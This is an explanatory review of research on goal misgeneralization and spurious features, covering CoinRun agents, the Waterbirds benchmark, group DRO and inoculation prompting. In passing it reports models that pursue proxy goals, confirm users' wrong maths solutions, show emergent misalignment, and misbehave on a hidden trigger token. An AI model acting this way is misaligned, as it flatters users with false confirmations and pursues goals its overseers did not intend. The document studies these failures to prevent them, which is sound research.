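# Known and unknown spurious features in preventing goal misgeneralization

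## What is goal misgeneralization, and what do spurious features have to do with it?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. It can happen when a different goal, called a proxy goal, calls for nearly the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. A similar, older problem in machine learning is that a classifier may rely on a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so later. Researchers have worked for years on ways to prevent this. Some methods work only once people have identified the misleading feature, while others try to find it by comparing several training datasets. It is unclear whether either kind would work for an agent with a wrong goal, especially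 one nobody anticipated.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the standard example. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts by trial and error, and training adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. Here the agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The team trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so that it could not rely on a memorized route. In every level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

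For the test, the team moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent reached the right end as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that dies on the way misses the coin whatever its goal, so a low score alone would not show that it had learned the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes separately. A capability failure meant that the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end, and they measured how often this happened on levels like the training ones. They then moved the coin and counted goal misgeneralization whenever the agent missed it but still reached the end. Because an agent heading right will bump into some coins by accident, they also worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible.

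By that measure, the coin had some influence on their agent, which missed somewhat fewer coins than an agent that could not see them. Later replications give stronger evidence that agents ignore the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that their own CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or not. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, against 55.50 percent for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. They attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which seems plausible.

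This behaviour fits the proxy goal "go right", but it also fits "reach the end wall". To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far. The critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. Two parts of the same system had thus learned different proxies for getting the coin.

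Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But a designer has to realize that the coin's position could matter before randomizing it.

### A formal definition

Armstrong and colleagues state the definition compactly. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training situations and $\mathcal{E}'$ the set of new ones. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi^{R}$ is a policy that maximizes expected reward under $R$. The agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward $R'$ such that

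$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

In training, the agent's behavior is consistent with maximizing either $R$ or $R'$, but in the new situations it is consistent only with maximizing $R'$. In CoinRun, $R$ rewards the agent when it first gets the coin and $R'$ when it first reaches the right end, which are the same event on the training levels.

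The definition assumes that $R$ is correct, which separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where a flawed reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. "Pursuing a goal" here describes what the agent does and implies nothing about its desires or inner representations.

The definition doesn't specify how far apart two policies must be. Langosco and colleagues' own version is similarly vague. It requires that the agent act in a goal-directed way and receive low reward. They formalized goal-directedness by comparing how well goal-seeking policies and arbitrary fixed rules explain the agent's path. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing path came from a goal-seeker, and about 0.07 for the path of a policy that got lost. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formalized "low reward". *Mitigating Goal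 Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does set a constant threshold $C$ for how far a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal must fall short on the intended one, though someone still has to choose $C$.

Shah and colleagues add a condition that matters more in practice. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise the failure is a lack of skill. Their definition also applies beyond reinforcement learning, and one of their examples involves no game or reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression has exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the model asks the user for their values and then gives the answer. Gopher did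 well on expressions with one or three unknowns. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer, 8, only after the user had replied. The ten examples fitted "ask only for what you need" and "always ask something first" equally well, and Gopher's behaviour matched the second.

### Core features, spurious features and ordinary training

In classification, a core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every situation of interest. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) describes spurious features as patterns that correlate with the label in the training data but are not inherently relevant, such as the background when the task is to classify the object in the foreground. Shah and colleagues retell a well-known example of a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Its makers deliberately chose training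 pictures in which every wolf had snow around it, and the classifier then answered "wolf" wherever there was snow. The animal's appearance is the core feature, and the snow is spurious.

A definition based only on training statistics can't distinguish spurious features from reliable ones. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which $P_{tr}(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P_{tr}(Y=y)$, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label in the training data. Snow meets this definition, but so does the shape of a wolf's muzzle. They differ in whether the correlation holds outside the training data, which no statistic of the pooled training data can establish.

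Ordinary training works on exactly such pooled data. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average error over all $N$ training examples:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ measures the error. Now suppose that a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$ take the same value on every training example. Any rule $h$ then gives $h(c(x_i)) = h(s(x_i))$ for every $i$, so a model that uses $c$ and a model that uses $s$ make identical predictions, with identical errors and the same average. The objective ties. This is complete correlation, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) includes it explicitly among spurious correlations,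 noting that an earlier account leaves it out.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for agents. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge badly elsewhere, a training procedure that may output any agent that is optimal in training may output one that misgeneralizes. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. It also assumes that the procedure has no bias toward some of these agents over others, while real training procedures have strong biases.

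Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured such biases. They trained image networks on pictures of objects in which two properties, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well, and then tested how accurately a simple decoder could read each property from the networks' inner layers. The decoder read colour much more accurately than shape, and shape much more accurately than texture. This ranking matched how easily the decoder could read each property before the networks were trained. When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, training even made shape harder to read in some layers than before.

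This ranking does not hold everywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of the trials, again favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on objects of various colours and shapes, and these agents tended to favour shape. In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often, although nothing in training had required consistency between objects. Agents' preferences between features are therefore systematic, but they depend on the set-up, and a designer cannot infer them from the reward.

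When the spurious feature sometimes fails in training, the objective favours a reliable core feature, because a rule built on it makes fewer errors. Training may still not find that rule. Hermann and Lampinen saw an easy feature suppress a harder one that predicted the label better, and *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) derives a similar failure mathematically for a small two-layer network. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ordinary ERM networks, using held-out data in which the spurious correlation no longer held, and the networks did about as well as ones trained with specialized methods. The inner layers had already learned the core feature, but the last layer had relied on the spurious one. This repair needs data that break the correlation, however, and the original CoinRun levels contain none.

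### From labels to rewards

The same ideas apply to agents, with reward in place of the label and candidate goals in place of features. Touching the coin is the core feature, being at the right end is the spurious one, and the two are perfectly correlated in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues also make this connection. They argue that the training levels underspecify how reward depends on the situation, so what the agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues extend the concept of goal misgeneralization to classifiers, and count the wolf classifier as a case of it.

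The analogy is imperfect in several ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization concerns shortcut reward functions, whereas a shortcut can also be just a policy. An agent that has memorized a sequence of jumps uses a shortcut without pursuing a goal, and it fails on a new level. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, reached the right-hand end of levels it had never seen. Capabilities and goals are also hard to distinguish in a classifier. Shah and colleagues describe the wolf classifier's capability as "image feature detection", which is a less substantial capability than navigating a maze.

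A classifier outputs the label it is trained to predict, but an agent outputs actions, which the reward only scores. A method that corrects the agent's prediction of reward therefore may not correct its behaviour. One reason for concern is that the CoinRun agent ran straight through the wall that its own critic valued most.

The most awkward difference is that a proxy goal may be a means to the intended one. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Unlike snow, which merely accompanies wolves, keys help to bring about the reward, and an agent that learned to disregard them would never open a chest. It is therefore unclear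 how remedies that make a model ignore the spurious feature would help in a case like this.

### Four states of knowledge

Remedies for spurious features differ most in what people need to know beforehand. What people know falls into four cases, and the designer of a CoinRun agent could be in any of them.

A spurious feature is easiest to handle when people have identified it and labelled every example for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) labels each example with its class and whether the misleading feature is present, then groups examples by that pair of labels. Wolves in snow and wolves on grass, for example, are separate groups. All but one of the correction methods it compares need these labels. A CoinRun designer in this position knows that the agent may learn to pursue the right end of the level instead of the coin,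 and has a record of whether the agent reached each in every training run. The record would show that no run reached one without the other. Labels alone cannot fill an empty group, so the designer has to build new levels.

People can often name a spurious feature but have not labelled the data for it. For example, the CoinRun designer might suspect the coin's position but have kept only video of the runs. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) lists methods that infer the groups in the training data, for instance from the examples that a first model gets wrong. These methods still need group labels on the validation data, which is set aside for choosing the final model, because those labels specify which bias to address. The designer would therefore have to annotate some levels by hand, which takes an afternoon for a video game but may be impractical for a large collection of text.

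A designer who has never thought about the coin's position may still know where the data came from. In this case the data is labeled only by environment, which here means a portion of the training data collected under its own conditions, not a game world. For example, the designer might have used three level generators and recorded which one produced each level. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and related methods compare environments and look for features that support the same prediction in all of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such methods might help against goal misgeneralization. The generators would have to differ in where they put the coin, because if all three put it at the right end, the method could not distinguish the coin from its position.

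Finally, developers may have no labels beyond the reward and no suspicion that a feature is spurious. The CoinRun problem probably came about in roughly this way. The game's makers built it to measure generalization and put the coin at the right end of its default levels, presumably without meaning to mislead agents. Shah and colleagues point out that any training process leaves countless features fixed like this. Their hypothetical example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants for a user who only wants to see friends, and keeps booking them after the pandemic begins.

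A designer may know about some spurious features in a dataset but not others. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tests this case with images that contain two spurious features, a known one that is labelled and an unknown one, colour, that is not. Methods that used the labels reduced reliance on the known feature but not necessarily on colour. The less a method depended on the labels, the more robust it was to both features.

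## What can be done once the spurious feature has been named?

Once people have named a spurious feature, they can give more weight to the training examples in which it misleads. This works well on image benchmarks, as long as the training data contain some of those examples. Designers of agents can often create them, for instance by moving the coin. For language models, another option is to describe the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts. But a model may rely on several spurious features, and suppressing one can make it perform worse on examples where another misleads.

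### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, now a standard test for these methods, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 percent of the waterbirds have an ocean or lake behind them and 95 percent of the landbirds have a forest, so the background is a spurious feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes of the four groups, but in the wrong order for their group names. Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land, which gives these counts:

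| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95 percent, and gets the other 240 wrong. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognize birds. Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues put each kind of bird on land and on water equally often in the test images. When they calculated average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

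With ordinary training (ERM), the network classified 97.3 percent of the test images correctly on average but only 60.0 percent in the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Presumably it had memorized many of those exceptions without learning what they had in common.

### Reweighting and subsampling

The simplest remedy is to make the groups count equally. Reweighting multiplies the error on each example by a weight that depends on its group:

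$$\hat{\theta}_w = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w_g = \frac{N}{n_g},$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example $i$ and $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. A background rule is now wrong on half of the total weight instead of 5 percent of it, while a rule that recognizes the bird still makes no errors. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect by drawing each group equally often during training.

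Subsampling discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this would leave 224 images, less than 5 percent of the dataset. Still, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling and reweighting matched the best methods of the time, while being faster to train and adding no settings to tune.

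In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7 to 88.0 percent, while average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 95.1 percent. Reweighting did not help on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy there fell from 66.4 to 64.8 percent, apparently because reweighting overemphasized the rarest group and neglected the others.

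### Group distributionally robust optimization

Fixed weights assume that the smallest groups are the hardest. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, measures which group is doing worst and trains on that. It minimizes the largest of the average group errors:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

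The maximum is awkward to optimize directly, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrote the objective with a weight $q_g$ for each group, where the weights are at least zero and add up to one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms are equivalent, since the maximum over $q$ is reached by putting all the weight on the worst group. Training then alternates between the two sets of variables. At each step the algorithm picks a group $g$ at random and an example $(x,y)$ from it, and performs the updates

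$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big), \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(f_\theta(x),y),$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. If $\eta_q$ is 0.1, for example, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by about 1.22 before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by only about 1.01. Groups with persistent errors gradually gain influence over the model. An earlier algorithm switched to the single worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

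Group DRO has a weakness in networks large enough to fit every training image. The training error approaches zero in every group, including the worst, which leaves nothing for training to correct, even though the network may still do badly on new images from the rare groups. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where gender is spuriously correlated with hair colour, group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds, at 76.9 percent, but this was still well below what the method can achieve.

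Sagawa and colleagues solved this by keeping the network from fitting the data perfectly. On Waterbirds they raised the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000-fold, and worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose to 84.6 percent. Under ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3 percent, because a network that can't fit every image has the lowest average error when it gets the small groups wrong.

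Even then, the smallest group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. The team therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, so that training would push for lower error on groups with fewer examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose again, to 90.5 percent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

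A designer can benefit from naming something close to the spurious feature, even if the resulting groups are not exactly right. One test on CelebA replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when training used the correct groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training.

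### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, which Izmailov and colleagues also used, replaces only the network's final layer, whereas both methods so far change how the whole network learns. Developers run a small set of images, balanced across the groups, through the network and record the output of its second-to-last layer. They then train a new final layer on those outputs, which amounts to logistic regression and takes little computation.

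Kirichenko and colleagues showed on Waterbirds that an ordinary network can learn the core feature well even when it is trained on spuriously correlated data. They trained a network on images with the usual 95 percent correlation and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7 percent. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only one point higher on the grey images. The first network could recognize the birds almost as well, which is why retraining only the last layer can be enough.

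*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared group DRO and last-layer retraining under the same settings. The table shows those results beside the ones from 2019, in percent. A dash means that the comparison did not include the method or gave only its worst-group accuracy.

| Method on Waterbirds | Average, 2019 | Worst group, 2019 | Worst group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 97.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
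| Reweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | – |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 86.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.2 |

All the remedies clearly beat ordinary training, but their ranking is less certain. Even the result for ordinary training differs by ten points between the two comparisons. Sagawa and colleagues tried many settings and kept the model with the best validation accuracy, whereas Alavi used the final model from each run.

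Choosing the model this way also requires knowing the groups. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter much more for model selection than for training. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because it shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set with the same imbalance as the training data would make tuning harder and noisier.

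### Moving the coin in some of the levels

In a simulated game, a designer who has named the spurious feature can produce more of the rare cases. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Agents trained on more of these levels ran past the coin to the end less often, and placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels was enough for a large improvement.

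Two percent is a smaller share of exceptions than in Waterbirds, where 5 percent of the images broke the correlation and ordinary training still did poorly. The difference in results may be partly due to absolute numbers, since 2 percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, while Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions, with as few as 56 in one group.

Shah and colleagues instead widened the range of places where the coin could appear in all of the training levels. Agents that had seen the coin only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere, including far to the left of any position in training. It was enough that running to the end no longer reliably got them the coin, so they did not need to see every possible position.

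A small amount of variation isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers. This may be because an agent heading for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so it loses little reward in training by pursuing the wrong goal.

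The designer also has to vary the right part of training. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn no reward. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes saw enough monster-free situations to switch to apples. Longer episodes fixed the problem, but a designer would be unlikely to think of them without first suspecting that the agent might value shields for their own sake.

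### When the correlation is complete

Now suppose that the 240 exceptional images were missing from Waterbirds. Two of the four groups would be empty. A model that recognizes birds and a model that recognizes backgrounds would then tie, as in ordinary training, with the same error $L_g$ in each remaining group. For any choice of weights,

$$\sum_{g:\,n_g>0} w_g L_g(\theta_{\text{bird}}) = \sum_{g:\,n_g>0} w_g L_g(\theta_{\text{background}}).$$

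Reweighting therefore cannot favour the first model over the second. Group DRO cannot either, because the two models have identical group errors and so the same largest error. The reweighting formula also divides by zero, the size of an empty group. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always appeared on land. Worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4 percent. But the same network reached 94 percent on grey backgrounds, so it had the features it needed to recognize the birds. In such a case, retraining the last layer on a small balanced set of images might be enough to correct the network's reliance on the background.

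But this network had already learned about many kinds of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images, one above the other. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom image was the core feature and showed a digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle, depending on the version of the task. When the two features were completely correlated, all the networks relied entirely on the top digit. The researchers could still read the bottom digit or the clothing accurately from the inner layers, but not the vehicle, which is much harder to recognize. When 1 percent of the training pairs broke the correlation, the researchers could read the vehicle almost as well as an ideal network could.

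The missing examples can be added after training if the network has learned the core feature anyway, and a few may be enough. Otherwise, they have to be included during training.

### Naming the feature in a prompt

With language models, developers can name an unwanted feature without labelling any groups. One method, inoculation prompting, is used during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on sample prompts and responses. When the responses show both a useful behaviour and an unwanted one, the developers leave them unchanged but add an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. They remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

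Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the idea with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. They attribute this to the instruction making the Spanish responses less surprising to the model, so that training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour.

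Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on a classic spurious correlation. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the concepts it mentioned, such as food or ambiance, which made the correlation easier to learn. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were all rated 3 or 4, and the others were all rated 0, 1 or 2. In the test data they reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. They averaged the accuracy for each rating and repeated the training at least ten times with different random seeds.

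The inoculation prompts were instructions to give a higher score to reviews with the ambiance tag. Models trained with these prompts did much better on the reversed reviews than both the original Llama and models trained without the prompts. The best of the six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Even the worst worked substantially better than training with unchanged prompts and adding a corrective instruction at test time.

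To test whether the instruction's content mattered, Wichers and colleagues replaced ambiance with another concept, such as food or shoe size. These prompts did much worse, so a designer who names the wrong feature loses most of the benefit. The method did work for food in a second dataset, which had no tags and where food was the spurious feature.

No training review that mentioned ambiance had a low rating, so a method that relies on group labels would have had no examples for that group. Inoculation prompting could still help because the model had learned in earlier training what ambiance is and how to follow instructions. The model also needed the rest of the review to fit the training ratings, since ambiance alone does not distinguish a 3 from a 4.

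Another of their experiments is closer to CoinRun. The team fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, on conversations in which a user proposes the solution to a maths problem. The user was always right, and the model learned to praise the user and confirm the solution before working through the problem. In this training data, confirming correct solutions and confirming whatever the user proposes produce the same responses. Without inoculation, the model learned to confirm wrong solutions too. Most of the prompts that told it to treat the user as correct reduced this tendency, but how much depended on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

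### How vague can the prompt be?

In the restaurant experiment, prompts that specified which reviews to rate higher worked better than vaguer ones. This suggests that knowing the spurious feature helps designers write more effective prompts.

Tan and colleagues had more success with general prompts. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, as did a detailed description of the code's hidden errors. A placebo prompt that closely resembled the detailed one but did not mention errors had no such effect.

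In a further test, the models learned to misbehave only when a particular string of characters appeared in the prompt. An inoculation prompt worked even if it said only that an unusual token would cause an unusual behaviour. A prompt that mentioned unusual behaviour but no token was much less effective, which suggests that the instruction had to describe the pattern but not its details. This is discouraging, because the less effective prompt most closely matches the situation of a designer who suspects that something is wrong but does not know what.

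Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing between prompts by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. This measure correlated with the later benefit at 0.90 in the restaurant experiment, but only at 0.57 to 0.69 in three other cases. The designer must also know which behaviour to measure.

### Limits of inoculation and two repairs

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) summarizes the problems researchers have since found with inoculation prompting. The prompt has to be able to elicit the unwanted behaviour, so the method fails if the model refuses or lacks the ability. The method can also suppress wanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can lead the model to try more of it. The unwanted behaviour may also remain in the model and reappear in response to prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt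 or even negate it.

Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model. They first train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted behaviour. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They remove the first adapter after training and keep the second in the finished model.

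Inoculation adapters help with behaviour that no prompt can elicit. In one test, the training responses were in French and in a cipher that the model could not yet write. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. Across nine set-ups, adapters offered the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted behaviour and preserving the wanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. The basic adapter also left far fewer ways to bring the unwanted behaviour back. Versions that preserved more of the wanted behaviour generally suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and left more ways to bring it back.

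In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) keep the inoculation prompt but exempt some of the data from it. Their method, stratified inoculation, needs a small share of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, 5 percent of the examples were clean, and they repeated these until they filled a quarter of the training positions. They gave the clean examples varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted behaviour, and gave all the others the inoculation prompt. In all six set-ups, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with standard inoculation. They also retained more of the wanted behaviour on average.

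These clean examples serve the same purpose as the landbirds on water, and repeating them is a form of reweighting. Repetition helped even when only 1 percent of the data was clean. However, someone has to identify the clean examples. Treating mixed examples as clean brought back much of the unwanted behaviour, whereas treating clean ones as mixed did little harm. Naming the spurious feature is therefore not enough for either repair. Adapters need examples of the unwanted behaviour on its own, and stratified inoculation needs examples without it.

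### Correcting reward models for length and format

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Reward models also rely on spurious features, and tend to favour long or neatly formatted responses, sometimes over more accurate ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier corrections, including controls for length during training and regressions that adjust the finished scores.

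Their own method requires no retraining. They generated 500 pairs of responses in which both had the same words, but one used headings, bullet points and other formatting while the other was plain text. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into simpler components, to find the ten components that responded most consistently to the formatting. On a set of comparisons designed to be hard for models that judge by style, setting these components to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

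Formatting is an easy target because people can add or remove it without changing the content, and most of the relevant components were in the first few layers. Producing pairs that isolate a subtler preference would be harder. The correction also applies to the reward, and an agent's behaviour need not follow its own estimate of reward, as the CoinRun agent and its critic showed.

### Several spurious features at once

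Real data usually contain more than one spurious feature. Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that suppressing one can make a model do worse on examples where another is misleading, and called this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two spurious features, the background and an object that appears with the car. Alavi used UrbanCars to test a method that gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong. The method removed the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds, but the loss from misleading objects grew to 16.4 points.

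Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model, in which each feature adds to the evidence for one label or the other. Let $s_c$ be the strength of the core feature and $s_j$ the strength of spurious feature $j$. Among the spurious features that nobody has suppressed, let $A$ be those that point to the right label in a given group and $B$ those that point to the wrong one. The model classifies the group correctly when

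$$\Big(s_c + \sum_{j \in A} s_j\Big) - \sum_{j \in B} s_j > 0.$$

Suppose the bird has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark on the photograph 2. When only the background points to the wrong answer, the total is $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$, and the model is right. If the designer suppresses the watermark, the total becomes $3 - 4 = -1$, and the model is wrong. The watermark had happened to offset the background. The model gives the background no more weight than before, so a new failure of this kind does not prove that the model relies more on the remaining spurious feature.

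The total in the worst case, when both features mislead, still rises from $-3$ to $-1$. Alavi proves that in this model, suppressing another spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy. The designer also doesn't have to find every spurious feature. Suppressing the background alone would leave $3 - 2 = 1$ in the worst case, which is enough to get the right answer in every group.

Experiments with photographs gave similar results. Alavi added watermarks to a version of Waterbirds, then suppressed the watermark, the background, or both by editing the images so that the suppressed feature no longer predicted the label. Suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading, and suppressing the background lowered it from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from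 66.5 percent to 85.8 percent with the watermark suppressed, 93.4 percent with the background suppressed, and 98.2 percent with both suppressed.

Group labels become less useful as the number of features grows, because each new two-valued feature doubles the number of groups. In another experiment, Alavi trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 8,000 images with four spurious features, each of which agreed with the label 95 percent of the time. On average, fewer than one image in such a dataset would have all four features disagreeing with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4 percent for group DRO and 43.6 percent for last-layer retraining. Editing the images supplies the missing combinations of features, as moving the coin does, and it raised worst-group accuracy to about 71 percent, close to the accuracy possible with the core feature alone.

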